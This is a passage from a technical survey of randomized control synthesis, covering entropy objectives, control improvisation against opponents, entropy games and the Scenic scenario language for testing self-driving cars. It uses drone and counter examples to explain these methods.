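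*Causal entropy* measures the randomness of the agent's own choices only. *Entropy-Guided Control Improvisation* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Junges and colleagues, 2021) uses it for agents that face both chance and an opponent. *Entropy-Regularized Stochastic Games* (2019) notes that choosing uniformly maximizes causal entropy if every state offers the same actions and there are no other constraints. In the ridge example, the drone would choose each action half the time.

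### Entropy or a cap on each path

Even without noise, a high-entropy policy can have a likely path, as the example with two low-cost traces showed, and the effect can be much stronger than in that example. Suppose an agent follows one path half the time and spreads the other half evenly over 2²⁰ others, about a million. The favored path contributes 1/2 × 1 bit and the others together contribute 1/2 × 21 bits, for a total of 11 bits. An even choice among 2,048 paths has the same entropy, but an opponent who guesses the most likely path is right half the time in the first case and once in 2,048 attempts in the second.

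If no path has a probability above ρ, the entropy is at least log₂(1/ρ), so a cap of 1/2,048 guarantees at least 11 bits. An entropy requirement, however, puts only a very weak limit on the probability of any one path. With about a million possible paths, the maximum entropy is 20 bits, and a requirement of 11 bits still allows an observer to guess the path correctly half the time. To keep the success rate at or below 1%, the requirement would have to be about 19.9 bits, which leaves almost no room for any other goal.

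If the environment is deterministic, the number of paths is finite and nothing else restricts the policy, maximizing entropy makes every path equally likely, which also meets the tightest possible cap on the probability of any one path. Maximizing entropy and minimizing that cap lead to different policies when time limits, penalties or noise make equal probabilities impossible or too heavily penalized.

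Capping the probability of each path is hard in the convex program because the program has no variable for a path's probability, and there can be exponentially many paths. A designer can instead limit each action to a fraction c of the visits to its state, with the linear inequality x(s, a) ≤ c · v(s). If different actions lead to different states and every path includes at least 11 choices with c = 1/2, no path has a probability above 1/2,048. But this cap can't apply in states where only one action is safe.

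### Patrols that never end

A patrol that runs indefinitely has infinite total entropy under any policy that keeps randomizing. In *Entropy Rate Maximization of Markov Decision Processes under Linear Temporal Logic Tasks*, Chen, Li and Yin (2022) argue that maximizing total entropy essentially yields a policy that randomizes for a while and then becomes completely predictable. They instead maximize the *entropy rate*, the long-run average entropy per step. It equals the sum, over all states, of the fraction of time the agent spends in each state times that state's local entropy.

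The rule against adjacent 1s shows how a maximum-entropy policy differs from uniform choice. Suppose the generator runs forever and produces a 1 with probability p whenever the rule allows it. After each 1 it must produce a 0, which adds no entropy. Uniform choice, with p = 1/2, gives 0.667 bits per symbol. The best value, p = 0.382, gives 0.694 bits because it makes free choices more frequent, which outweighs the lower entropy of each one. This maximum is log₂ 1.618, where 1.618 is the factor by which the number of valid traces grows with each added symbol.

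If the agent can get from any state to any other, a convex program much like the earlier one finds the best policy. Its variables are long-run frequencies, which add up to 1, rather than expected counts. In general, the agent must also choose where to settle, since it may be unable to return from some parts of the map. The algorithm of Chen and colleagues starts with the end components that the agent can't leave and works backwards. At each earlier component, it compares the entropy rate of staying with the best rate available after leaving. The policy satisfies the rule with probability 1, and the computation takes polynomial time.

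In the first case study, a robot had to visit certain cells infinitely often on a map with one-way passages. It settled in a pair of connected regions because a single region offered less variety. Its actions were all equally likely only at the center of each region. An observer needed an average of 2.56 questions per step to follow the robot, compared with 0 under a policy that maximized total entropy.

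In the second case study, the robot carried data between two types of station in one of three regions, each with its own delivery deadline. The highest entropy rates for the three regions were 0.68, 0.86 and 0.81 bits per step, so the robot settled in the second region. The researchers then varied that region's deadline.

| Deadline in steps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
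| Highest entropy rate (bits per step) | 0 | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 1.18 |

With a deadline of one step, the robot is completely predictable. Extending the deadline to three steps raises the entropy rate to more than half of what is possible without a deadline, and each further step adds less.

The entropy rate does not depend on anything that happens before the robot settles, however long that takes. The algorithm therefore uses a deterministic policy for the approach, which an opponent could predict. Chen and colleagues suggest using the method of Savas and colleagues for the approach instead.

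### Where the agent is at each moment

*Entropy Objectives in Markov Decision Processes* (Akshay, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) studies a different quantity, the entropy of the agent's position at a single moment. Suppose a robot flips a fair coin at every step to choose which of two rooms to be in. After 100 steps, its path has 100 bits of entropy, but its position at any moment has only 1 bit.

They also have the opposite goal of keeping this entropy low at every step, after an optional warm-up period. One motivation is a model of drug absorption in which each molecule moves randomly between states. One can measure the share of molecules in each state, and the aim is to keep the molecules concentrated in a few states.

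This problem is NP-hard. For some fixed margin of error, no polynomial-time algorithm can even approximate the answer unless a fast randomized algorithm can decide whether a logical formula has a solution. The proof turns a formula into a decision process. Each variable becomes a state with two actions, "true" and "false", and each clause becomes a state with three actions, one for each way to satisfy it. Most of the starting probability is on the variable states, and a little is on the clause states. If the formula has a solution, the probability from the clauses can move to the values already chosen for the variables. If at least a tenth of the clauses must fail, some of the probability from the clauses moves to other values, which raises the entropy by at least a fixed amount.

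Maximizing entropy over a convex set of distributions is a standard problem because entropy is concave, so the result doesn't mean that planning for variety is hard. The minimum lies at a corner of the set, and there may be exponentially many corners to check.

| | Path entropy | Entropy rate | Entropy of position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | high | high | low at every moment |
| Can be infinite | yes | no | no |
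| Computation | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-hard, even approximately |
| What the policy must know | current product state | current product state | current distribution over states |

The last row also differs in what the policy needs to know. In one five-state example, every policy based only on the current state lets the entropy reach at least 1.11 bits at some point. Alternating between two actions keeps it at or below 1.05 bits, but the policy must remember whether the current step is odd or even. Akshay and colleagues prove that a policy that knows the current distribution over states can do as well as one that remembers the whole history.

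Randomization can also help keep the entropy low. In another example, one action spreads the agent evenly over five states at the first step, and the other does so at the second step. Either action alone leads to a peak entropy of log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. If the agent picks each action with probability 1/2, only half of the probability is spread out at any moment, and the entropy never exceeds 2.16 bits.

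The paper also gives an algorithm that searches for a policy together with a set of linear inequalities that the distribution will always satisfy. Any bound it returns is valid, but it can be far from the best one. On a four-state example, it returned a bound of 1.91 bits, when 1.57 was possible.

### Learned policies near a constraint

All of these methods need a model of the environment. *Reinforcement learning* needs no model, because the program learns a policy by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. *Entropy regularization* adds a bonus at each step, equal to the entropy of the program's choice of action times a setting called the *temperature*. The bonus is usually meant to make the program explore while it learns. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues found in *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) that it also pushes the finished policy away from constraint violations.

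In one example, a robot walks along a cliff on a grid. In most cells it can move in four directions, so its choice has up to 2 bits of entropy. At the edge only three moves are safe, which limits a safe policy to 1.58 bits. Cells that lead to the edge are also worth less, because the robot can expect a smaller entropy bonus later. Raising the temperature keeps the robot farther from the cliff, but it then takes longer to reach its target.

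In this version of the grid, the robot can't step off the cliff. A learning program usually doesn't know in advance which actions are unsafe, so the designer subtracts a penalty from the reward after each failure. Massiani and colleagues prove two results about this approach, for environments with finitely many states and actions and no random transitions:

- For any small probability, a large enough penalty ensures that the policy takes each unsafe action with at most that probability.
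- With a large enough penalty, a policy that always takes the most likely action is completely safe.

Neither result gives an agent that is both random and certain to be safe. An entropy-regularized policy gives every action a positive probability, so no finite penalty rules out unsafe ones. If the policy takes an unsafe action with probability 0.1% at each step, the chance of at least one unsafe action over 1,000 steps is 63%. Always taking the most likely action removes this risk, but it also removes the randomness, except where actions are tied.

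The proofs also don't cover resistance to disturbances, but there is experimental evidence for it. Massiani and colleagues trained policies to balance a pendulum and to make a one-legged robot hop, then tested them under random disturbances absent from training. Policies trained at higher temperatures withstood stronger disturbances. They were also more cautious, and at high temperatures the hopping robot sometimes learned to stand still. Raising the temperature without raising the penalty makes a policy less safe, because the entropy bonus eventually outweighs the penalty. The designer therefore has to raise both, and the required penalty can grow exponentially with the time between the point of no return and the failure.

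*When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) shows that entropy can also lead a policy into states from which it can't recover. In the paper's example, the first action leads to a good state or a bad one. In the good state, a tenth of the available actions earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn −20. In the bad state, every action earns −1. The best plan is to go to the good state and use only the rewarded tenth of the actions, but at the paper's temperature setting, that restriction forfeits an entropy bonus of about 2.3. The difference in reward is about 2, so the entropy-regularized policy favors the bad state, where it can act at random without reducing its reward.

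More training doesn't help, since this policy is optimal for the combined objective. Zhang and colleagues prove that one can add such traps to any decision process with a continuous range of actions without changing which policy earns the most reward. They also found the effect in a realistic model of a quadrotor drone. A standard entropy-regularized algorithm always failed to learn to follow a path, while a common algorithm that doesn't use the combined objective succeeded.

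In both studies, the entropy bonus favors states with many options. Near the cliff, the penalty makes unsafe actions so bad that they don't count as options. In the trap, all actions count because they are equally bad. The convex program of Savas and colleagues avoids trading the rule for entropy because it optimizes only over policies that satisfy the rule with the required probability. But if that probability is below 1, the resulting policy can still gain entropy from the permitted failures.

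## Staying random and correct when the environment reacts

A drone's surroundings may include another drone that watches it and responds, unlike wind, which can also push it off course. *Reactive synthesis* is the automatic construction of programs that satisfy a specification whatever their surroundings do. Fremont and Seshia added a randomness constraint to it and called the resulting problem *reactive control improvisation*.

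The improviser and an opponent take turns adding symbols to a trace until it reaches a fixed length, and both see all the symbols so far. Against every opponent, the trace must lie in I with probability 1 and in A with probability at least 1 − ε, and no trace may have a probability above ρ. Some opponents never randomize, so the improviser has to supply all the randomness. The problem sets no lower bound λ on a trace's probability, because an opponent with a choice of symbols can make any given trace impossible by choosing a different one.

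### Width

In Fremont and Seshia's running example, a counter starts at 0. The improviser and an opponent alternate turns, two each, with the improviser going first. On each turn, a player adds 1, subtracts 1 or leaves the counter unchanged. The hard constraint is that the counter stays between −2 and 2, and the soft property is that it ends at 0 or above. Of the 81 possible traces, 69 satisfy the hard constraint, and 44 of those also have the soft property. An improviser that chose all four moves could produce any of these traces, but the opponent's moves make most of them unavailable.

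The *width* of a set of traces, written W(I) or W(A), is the number of different traces in the set that the improviser can keep possible whatever the opponent does. It follows from three rules:

- A finished trace has width 1 if it belongs to the set and 0 if it doesn't.
- On the improviser's turn, the width is the sum of the widths after each possible symbol.
- On the opponent's turn, the width is the minimum of the widths after each possible symbol.

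The improviser can choose at random among all its moves, so the traces that follow each of them stay possible. The opponent can pick the single move that leaves the fewest. For the hard constraint, the rules give this table, where a dash marks a position the game can't reach:

| Symbols left | Next to move | Counter at 0 | At 1 or −1 | At 2 or −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nobody | 1 | 1 | 1 |
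| 1 | opponent | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | improviser | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | opponent | 2 | 1 | – |
| 4 | improviser | 4 | – | – |

With the counter at 2 and one symbol left, the opponent can add 1 and break the rule, so the width is 0. The first move can leave the counter at 0, which has width 2, or take it to 1 or −1, which each have width 1, so W(I) = 2 + 1 + 1 = 4.

W(A) is only 1. Before the opponent's last move, the counter must be at exactly 1, because the opponent can end at −1 from 0 or break the rule from 2. The improviser can guarantee this only if it adds 1 at the start and then returns to 1 on its second turn. This leaves one trace in A for each way the opponent might play. Different opponents produce different traces, but the width is only the number of traces the improviser can guarantee against any opponent.

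### When an improviser exists

Fremont and Seshia prove that an improviser exists exactly when W(I) ≥ 1/ρ and W(A) ≥ (1 − ε)/ρ. These conditions match those for the problem without an opponent and with λ = 0, except that they use width W instead of size.

Both conditions are necessary for the same reason as before. Against any fixed opponent, the probabilities of the possible traces must add up to the required probability, and each can be at most ρ.

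With ε = ρ = 1/2, the counter game is feasible because it meets the two requirements, W(I) ≥ 2 and W(A) ≥ 1. One solution is to add or subtract 1 with equal probability at first, then move the counter back towards 1 after adding or −1 after subtracting. With ρ = 1/3 and the same ε, the game is infeasible because it would need W(A) ≥ 3/2. Some opponents leave only one possible trace in A, and that trace would need a probability of at least 1/2 to satisfy the soft constraint but may have at most 1/3.

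The widths also determine the best trade-offs between the cap ρ and the failure rate ε. For any ρ of at least 1/W(I), the lowest failure rate the improviser can guarantee is 1 − ρW(A), or 0 if that is negative. For a given ε, the lowest possible cap is the larger of 1/W(I) and (1 − ε)/W(A). In the counter game, lowering the cap from 1/2 to 1/4 raises the lowest guaranteed failure rate from 1/2 to 3/4.

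### An improviser that ignores surplus traces

Reusing the random walk for automata, with each move weighted by its width, can violate the soft constraint. In the counter game, this walk adds 1 with probability 1/4, leaves the counter alone with probability 1/2 and subtracts 1 with probability 1/4. Against an opponent who always leaves the fewest traces, the four remaining traces are equally likely, so the single trace in A has probability 1/4, but the soft constraint requires 1/2.

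The improviser therefore gives traces in A a larger weight. Each of them gets w₁, the smaller of ρ and 1/W(A), and each of the other traces in I gets w₂, an equal share of the rest. In the counter game, w₁ = 1/2 and w₂ = 1/6. Adding 1 leads to the one trace in A, so the improviser adds 1 with probability 1/2. Leaving the counter alone leads to two other traces and has probability 1/3, and subtracting 1 leads to one other trace and has probability 1/6.

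Fixed weights can still fail when the opponent leaves more traces than it has to. Suppose a drone flies from its dock either to a junction or over a field. If it flies over the field, an opponent then forces it either straight home, which counts as a fast route, or to the junction. At the junction, the drone chooses a fast route or a slow one. This game has the same structure as an example from Fremont and Seshia, with W(I) = 3 and W(A) = 2, so it is feasible with ε = ρ = 1/3.

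If the opponent always sends the drone home from the field, only three routes are possible, and each must have probability 1/3. The drone therefore flies over the field with probability 1/3, and when it flies directly to the junction, it takes the fast route half the time. If the opponent instead sends it from the field to the junction, and it still takes the fast route half the time, only 1/2 of its flights are fast, but the soft constraint requires 2/3. The drone has to remember how it reached the junction and always take the fast route if it came over the field, so no policy based only on the current state solves this problem.

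Fremont and Seshia's improviser tracks how many traces in A and how many in I it still relies on. These counts start at W(A) and W(I). On each of its turns, the improviser divides both counts among the possible next symbols, ignoring any surplus traces the opponent has made available. In the counter game, suppose both players leave the counter unchanged on their first turns. Three traces in I are now guaranteed, including one in A, but the improviser was relying on two traces outside A. It drops one, for instance by never subtracting 1 on this turn, and chooses between the other two moves with equal probability.

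No improviser can guarantee a lower failure rate than one that ignores traces, but ignoring them may still do worse than necessary against a particular opponent. Suppose the drone must first fly to one of two gates, and the opponent then moves up or down. The drone can finish quickly only from the first gate if the opponent moves up, and only from the second if it moves down. The best policy is therefore to choose the first gate against an opponent who always moves up, and the second against one who always moves down. No policy is best against both, because the drone must choose a gate before the opponent moves. Fremont and Seshia show that, similarly, no single policy achieves the lowest possible cap ρ against every opponent.

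### The cost of an opponent

For deterministic automata, the width depends only on the automaton's state and the number of symbols left. An algorithm can solve the whole problem in polynomial time by filling in a table, row by row, like the one for the counter. The same method works for *reachability games*, in which a player must reach certain states, and *safety games*, in which a player must avoid them.

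For temporal logic, the problem is *PSPACE-hard*, meaning at least as hard as every problem that an algorithm can solve with polynomial memory. The proof uses logical formulas in which two players take turns setting the variables x₁, x₂, x₃, and so on. Deciding whether the first player can always make the formula true is PSPACE-hard. Temporal logic can express these games, so finding even one way to win is PSPACE-hard too. Fremont and Seshia conclude that requiring randomness makes synthesis no harder in this sense. Their algorithm for temporal logic computes the widths recursively in polynomial memory, but it may take exponential time, and they doubt that it is practical without further work.

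Nondeterministic automata, context-free grammars and ordinary logical formulas, which were #P-hard without an opponent, also become PSPACE-hard. The samplers that made formulas manageable rely on SAT solvers, which look for one solution and do not model an opponent's turns. Fremont suggests extending solvers for formulas with alternating players so that they can also count.

### Two drones on a grid

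Fremont and Seshia tested the method on a patrolling drone that shares a 7×7 grid with a second drone. The drones take turns, with 30 moves each. The patroller must visit four locations and never collide with the other drone, and with probability at least 3/4 it must not visit any of the four twice. The other drone may do anything except enter five cells near the center, which include the four locations. If it breaks that assumption, any behavior that follows satisfies the specification, so the guarantee no longer applies.

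The smallest achievable ρ was 2.2 × 10⁻¹², so the patroller can keep at least 450 billion traces possible against any opponent that respects the assumption. Against an opponent that never randomizes, the patroller's route has at least 38.7 bits of entropy, or about 1.3 bits per move out of a maximum of 2.

The drones flew the routes in a simulator that models their physical motion, and an autopilot turned grid moves into flight commands. One opponent flew in a fixed loop, and another moved towards the patroller whenever it could. In every simulation, the patroller visited all four locations without a collision, and its route against the looping opponent differed from run to run.

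Fremont gives the running times of an unoptimized Python program for several versions of the problem:

| Grid | Trace length | Automaton states | Time to build the improviser | Time per trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5×5 | 60 | 20,002 | 9.4 s | 0.86 ms |
| 5×5 | 900 | 20,002 | 140 s | 14 ms |
| 7×7 | 60 | 76,834 | 44 s | 0.96 ms |
| 13×13 | 60 | 913,954 | 630 s | 0.88 ms |

The time grows only in proportion to the length of the traces, but adding drones increases it much more. The automaton for the 7×7 grid tracks 49 positions for each drone, the 16 possible sets of visited locations and whose turn it is, so a third drone would multiply the number of states by at least 49.

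Fremont points out that the cap doesn't require the order of the four visits to vary, even if no full route is likely. Labels address this weakness in problems without an opponent.

### Adding chance

Treating everything outside the agent as an opponent is often too cautious. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues describe an agency that tests a new delivery drone by flying a second drone near it. The test drone should never collide with the new one, visit four houses within ten minutes with probability at least 0.8, and otherwise be as unpredictable as possible. If the new drone might do anything, the test drone has to stay so far away that it tests very little.

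Suppose the agency has occasionally seen the new drone turn around at a house, and estimates the probability at between 1% and 2%. A *stochastic game* can represent this estimate. In some states the agent chooses an action, in others an opponent does, and chance then determines the next state. Here the opponent chooses the exact probability of turning around within the estimated range.

A cap on the probability of each trace works poorly in such a game, because it can be either impossible to meet or too loose to require any randomization. Suppose the wind first carries a drone to one of ten places with equal probability. Only one route continues from one of these places, while the drone has a choice of routes from each of the other nine. The single route always has probability 1/10, so no cap below 1/10 is feasible. A cap of 1/10 or higher holds even if the drone never randomizes, because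 the wind already limits every route to a probability of 1/10.

The *causal entropy* of a policy avoids this problem by leaving out the environment's randomness. It is the expected sum, over the agent's turns, of the entropy of its next action given everything it has seen so far. If a drone flips a coin at its first stop and, half the time, flips another at a later stop, the causal entropy is 1 + 1/2 × 1 = 1.5 bits. Wind and opponents can change how many choices the agent gets to make, but they add no entropy of their own.

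The entropy of a choice is measured given only the history so far, because later events can reveal the choice. Suppose a drone picks the left or right gate with equal probability, and its next position shows which one it chose. Given only what came before, the choice has 1 bit of entropy, which is the uncertainty an observer faces at that moment, but it has none given the complete record of positions.

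Entropic reactive control improvisation keeps the hard and soft constraints but replaces the cap ρ with a lower bound on causal entropy. All three requirements must hold against every opponent in the stochastic game.

### The soft Bellman equations

The algorithm first adds a clock to the game so that no state repeats. It then works backwards from the end, removing every state from which the agent can no longer guarantee the hard constraint. Finally, it merges the remaining end states into two: "success" if the trace has the soft property and "failure" if it doesn't.

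If there is chance but no opponent, only success and entropy remain to be balanced. *Bellman equations* calculate the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. In the ordinary version, the value of a state is that of its best action. The *soft* version also gives credit for having several good actions. It has a *rationality parameter*, r, which sets how much success is worth compared with entropy:

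- V(success) = r and V(failure) = 0.
- Q(s, a), the value of action a in state s, is the average of V over the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities.
- V(s) is the natural logarithm of the sum of e^Q(s, a) over all available actions.
- The policy chooses action a with probability e^(Q(s, a) − V(s)).

Among all policies, this one maximizes the causal entropy in nats (about 1.44 bits each) plus r times the probability of success. A single pass from the end of the game to the start computes it.

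In the simplest case, the policy makes a single choice between an action that succeeds (Q = r) and one that fails (Q = 0), so it picks the successful action with probability eʳ/(eʳ + 1).

| r | Probability of success | Causal entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 bits |
| 1 | 73% | 0.84 bits |
| 2 | 88% | 0.53 bits |
| 4 | 98% | 0.13 bits |
| no limit | 100% | 0 bits |

### Uniform paths at r = 0

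Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues write that, as r approaches 0, the policy approaches the uniform distribution over the available actions. This is true for the single choice above, but the equations don't imply it in general.

At r = 0, both end states have V = 0, so e^V is 1. If the environment is deterministic, e^V for any earlier state is the sum of e^V over the states that its actions lead to. So e^V counts the ways to complete a path from each state, and the policy is the random walk that makes all complete paths equally likely.

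For the earlier drone, which flies to its base either directly or through a junction with two onward routes, this policy has a causal entropy of 1.58 bits, while choosing actions uniformly gives 1.5 bits. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues correctly state that the policy at r = 0 has the highest causal entropy, so here it can't be the one that chooses actions uniformly. The two policies are the same if all actions in each state lead to equal values, as when every state offers the same number of actions and all paths are equally long.

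This appears to be an error in the wording, not the method. The paper says elsewhere that the method agrees with Fremont and Seshia's improviser on deterministic games, which requires equal probabilities for paths. If the opponent tries to minimize the entropy, e^V at r = 0 is a sum on the agent's turns and a minimum on the opponent's, which is also the rule for width. The highest causal entropy an agent can guarantee in a deterministic game is therefore log₂ W(I), or 2 bits in the counter game.

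When an action's outcome is random, Q averages V rather than e^V, so the action's path count is a geometric mean. If an action is equally likely to lead to a place with one onward path or a place with four, it counts as √(1 × 4) = 2 paths, fewer than the arithmetic average of 2.5.

### The trade-off curve

As r increases, the probability of success rises and the causal entropy falls, so the policies trace a curve of the best available combinations. A requirement is feasible if it lies on or below the curve. In the single-choice example, a success rate of 80% allows at most 0.72 bits of entropy, so requiring 80% and 0.7 bits is feasible, but requiring 80% and 0.8 bits is not.

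The set of achievable combinations of success rate and causal entropy is convex, because the agent can flip a coin at the start to decide which of two policies to follow. Its success rate is then the average of the two policies' success rates, and its causal entropy is at least the average of theirs. We can therefore use a few points on the curve to decide whether many requirements can be met, without further calculation.

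To find a suitable r, the algorithm computes both ends of the curve, doubles r from 1 until the entropy falls to the required level or below, and then does a binary search between the last two values. Evaluating each r takes time proportional to the size of the game. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues observe that the policy for r = 100 is nearly as successful as any policy can be, so few doublings are needed. The search might never stop if the requirement lies exactly on the curve, but even the slightest change to the requirement avoids this.

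### Replanning against an opponent

An opponent can attack either the agent's success or its entropy, and a fixed r leaves the agent vulnerable. Suppose an opponent sends a drone to one of two places. The drone has two possible actions at the first place and four at the second, and only one action succeeds at each.

| Place | r | Probability of success | Causal entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | 1 | 73% | 0.84 bits |
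| second | 1 | 48% | 1.83 bits |
| second, after replanning | 2.85 | 85% | 0.84 bits |

With r = 1 everywhere, the drone can guarantee only a 48% chance of success and 0.84 bits of entropy, because the opponent can choose either place. But at the second place the drone has about one bit more entropy than it needs. If it raises r to 2.85 there, it gives up the surplus and succeeds 85% of the time. The guaranteed chance of success rises to 73%, and the guaranteed entropy stays at 0.84 bits.

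Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues call such policies *entropy matching*. The agent first assumes that the opponent will minimize its entropy. Whenever the opponent does something else, the agent raises r until the entropy still to come is just enough to meet the original requirement. Like the improviser that ignores surplus traces, the agent must remember how much randomness it still has to produce. They sketch a proof that if any policy can guarantee a combination of success and entropy, an entropy-matching policy can too.

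To replan quickly, the algorithm computes an approximate trade-off curve for every state in advance, working backwards from the end. At an opponent's state, a combination is achievable only if it remains achievable after every move the opponent could make. If the approximation is too coarse to show whether the requirement is feasible, the algorithm halves the permitted error and starts again.

The experiments used the two delivery drones on grids from 4×4 to 7×7, with 6 to 18 rounds. The new drone visited four houses in order, and after each visit it reversed direction with a probability between 1% and 2%. The algorithm produced policies for these problems. Its running time grew roughly in proportion to the size of the compressed game, which grew roughly in proportion to the number of rounds.

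Compression was essential, reducing an 8×8 game with 18 rounds to 6,861 nodes. The paper gives the uncompressed size as about 37,000 nodes, but the factors it lists multiply to 4.7 million.

These results concern speed only. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues don't report how varied the flights were or whether the test drone exposed any faults. They also treated avoiding collisions as part of the soft constraint, so the experiments didn't test the hard constraint.

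### Endless games and unknown models

Both methods need a finite horizon and a model of the game. The model can give some probabilities as ranges, but it must list every state and action.

The cap ρ has no obvious extension to infinite traces. An improviser that flips a coin once every thousand steps, forever, gives each infinite trace a probability of 0, so it satisfies any cap. A patrolling drone with no opponent can avoid infinite traces by returning to base and starting a new finite route. But Fremont warns that if there is an opponent, it will be in a different position when the next route begins, and the problem may be infeasible from there.

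An alternative is to measure how fast the width grows. Asarin, Cervelle and colleagues studied a similar quantity in *Entropy Games and Matrix Multiplication Games* (2015), before reactive control improvisation was introduced. In their *entropy games*, a player called People moves freely, while Despot tries to keep the number of People's possible behaviors small and Tribune tries to make it large. The payoff is the factor by which this number grows per turn in the long run. A randomizing agent corresponds to People and its opponent to Despot.

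In the counter game, the width is 4 with two turns each, 5 with three turns each, and only 102 with 100 turns each. Once the opponent has pushed the counter to 2, the improviser must move it back to 1, and the opponent pushes it to 2 again. The growth factor is therefore 1, so the guaranteed entropy per turn falls towards 0 as the game gets longer.

Asarin and colleagues prove that Despot and Tribune both have optimal strategies that depend only on the current state. Comparing the payoff with a given number is in NP ∩ coNP, so both "yes" and "no" answers have short proofs that can be checked quickly. *The operator approach to entropy games* (2019) defines values for games of fixed length as well as infinite ones. *Universal Complexity Bounds Based on Value Iteration for Stochastic Mean Payoff Games* (2022) bounds the time needed to solve entropy games with value iteration, which repeatedly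 updates an estimate for each state. The payoff counts behaviors without assigning them probabilities, so entropy games have no counterpart to the soft constraint.

*Entropy-Regularized Stochastic Games* covers infinite games with both chance and an opponent. Each player receives a payoff plus a bonus for its own causal entropy, and later stages count for less. The paper proves that policies based only on the current state are optimal and computes them by solving a series of convex problems. It includes the bonus because the players' model of the environment may be wrong. A player that trusts the model less can give entropy more weight, but the policies are still computed from that model. Because entropy is only a bonus, the method doesn't guarantee a minimum amount of randomness or that the policies satisfy a hard constraint.

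In *Stochastic Games with Distributional Entropy Objectives* (Krishna, Latha and colleagues, 2026), the payoff is the entropy of the distribution over states at each step, again with less weight on later steps. For example, one player tries to spread jobs among servers and the other tries to concentrate them. The outcome can depend on what a random choice means. Suppose each player controls half of the jobs and divides them between two servers. If the concentrating player commits first, the other can always balance the load and reach 1 bit. If the spreading player commits first, it can guarantee at most 0.81 bits. The gap disappears if each player instead picks one complete routing plan at random and the entropy is calculated after the draw. Krishna and colleagues also show that approximating the best payoff within some fixed margin is NP-hard even with one player. Their proof assumes only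 that P ≠ NP, which is weaker than the assumption Akshay and colleagues used for their related problem.

*Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Games with Linear Temporal Logic Objectives* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2020) removes the need for a model by letting a controller learn by trial and error when it knows neither the transition probabilities nor which transitions exist. The controller aims to maximize the probability of satisfying a temporal logic rule against an opponent, but it is not required to be random. *Learning Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games via Entropy-Regularized Policy Approximation* (2020) uses soft value functions like those above, but as an aid to learning rather than as a specification.

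| Work | Opponent | Horizon | Model | Rule the agent must satisfy | Randomness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fremont and Seshia | yes | finite | known | with probability 1 | cap on each trace |
| Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues | yes | finite | known, with ranges | with probability 1 | minimum causal entropy |
| Chen and colleagues | no | infinite | known | with probability 1 | highest entropy rate |
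| Asarin and colleagues | yes | infinite | known | only through the legal moves | growth in number of behaviors |
| *Entropy-Regularized Stochastic Games* | yes | finite or infinite | known, perhaps wrong | none | bonus for causal entropy |
| Bozkurt and colleagues | yes | infinite | unknown | with the highest probability possible | none required |

None of these methods enforces both a hard constraint and a minimum amount of randomness against an opponent when the horizon is infinite or there is no model. Van de Glind's bachelor's thesis, *Control Improvisation for infinite regular languages and feature-based parameters* (2023), handles sets with infinitely many traces, but without an opponent. *Randomized Synthesis for Diversity and Cost Constraints with Control Improvisation* (2022) described extensions to opponents and to incomplete models as work in progress, but Fremont's list of theory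 papers includes no paper on either.

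## Languages that generate test scenarios

The methods so far, which count valid traces or search over a model of the environment, don't work well with a realistic driving simulator. A car can be anywhere on the road, so traces aren't built from a finite set of symbols. The simulator also computes all motion with its own code, which a synthesis algorithm can run but not analyze. Testers of self-driving cars therefore take the simpler approach of writing a *scenario program*, a short program that defines a distribution over test situations and the conditions each one must satisfy. A tool then samples situations from this distribution until one satisfies the conditions.

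Scenic is a language for writing programs that generate test scenarios, and several of its designers also worked on control improvisation. Fremont, Yue and colleagues (2019) introduced it for still scenes, such as images for training a car's vision system. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) extended it to scenes in which cars and pedestrians act over time.

### A short Scenic program

This program describes a parked car that pulls into the road as another car approaches:

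```
param map = localPath('town.xodr')
model scenic.domains.driving.model

behavior PullOut():
    trigger = Range(10, 20)
    while (distance from self to ego) > trigger:
        wait
    do FollowLaneBehavior()

ego = new Car with behavior FollowLaneBehavior()
spot = new OrientedPoint on visible curb
parked = new Car left of spot by Range(0.3, 0.8),
    facing Range(-5, 5) deg relative to roadDirection,
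    with behavior PullOut()

require (distance from ego to parked) > 20
require[0.8] (distance from ego to parked) < 35
require eventually (distance from ego to parked) < 10
```

The first two lines load a road map and a library that defines cars, curbs and the direction of traffic. The *ego* is the reference point of the scene and usually the car under test. Here it follows its lane, but in a real test the software being tested would drive it. The program doesn't specify where the ego starts, so Scenic places it by default at a uniformly random point on the road, facing in the direction of traffic.

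The next lines place the second car relative to the first. Scenic picks a random point on the part of the curb visible from the ego, then puts the car to the left of that point, which is the road side. `Range` stands for a uniform distribution, so the gap to the curb is between 0.3 and 0.8 meters, and the car is up to 5° out of line with the traffic. Scenic measures the gap from the side of the car but stores the position of the car's center, which therefore depends on the car's width. The width depends on the model, which is also random. Scenic works out the order in which to calculate these values.

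The behavior `PullOut` runs during the simulation, one time step at a time. It draws a trigger distance once, waits until the ego is closer than that, and then starts driving. In Scenic, `if` and `while` may depend on random values only inside a behavior. According to Scenic's tutorial, this restriction makes scenes easier to sample.

The last three lines are requirements. The first is a hard constraint that keeps the parked car from pulling out immediately. The second is a soft constraint with ε = 0.2, so the cars should start less than 35 meters apart in at least 80% of scenes. The third requires the ego to come within 10 meters of the parked car at some point in the simulation. Scenic also has built-in requirements, for instance that objects don't overlap.

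A tester can also start from a single recorded situation, such as a known failure, and add random noise to it with Scenic's `mutate` command. By default, the noise has a standard deviation of one meter in position and 5° in direction. Larger programs can choose at random between whole scenarios, each with its own weight. If a red-light runner has weight 2 and a jaywalker and a parked car have weight 1 each, the red-light runner has probability 1/2. On a road with no shoulder to park on, Scenic leaves out the parked car, and the red-light runner's probability rises to 2/3.

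### Draw, check, reject

Scenic uses rejection sampling. On each attempt, it runs the program once, drawing a value for every random parameter, and then checks the requirements.

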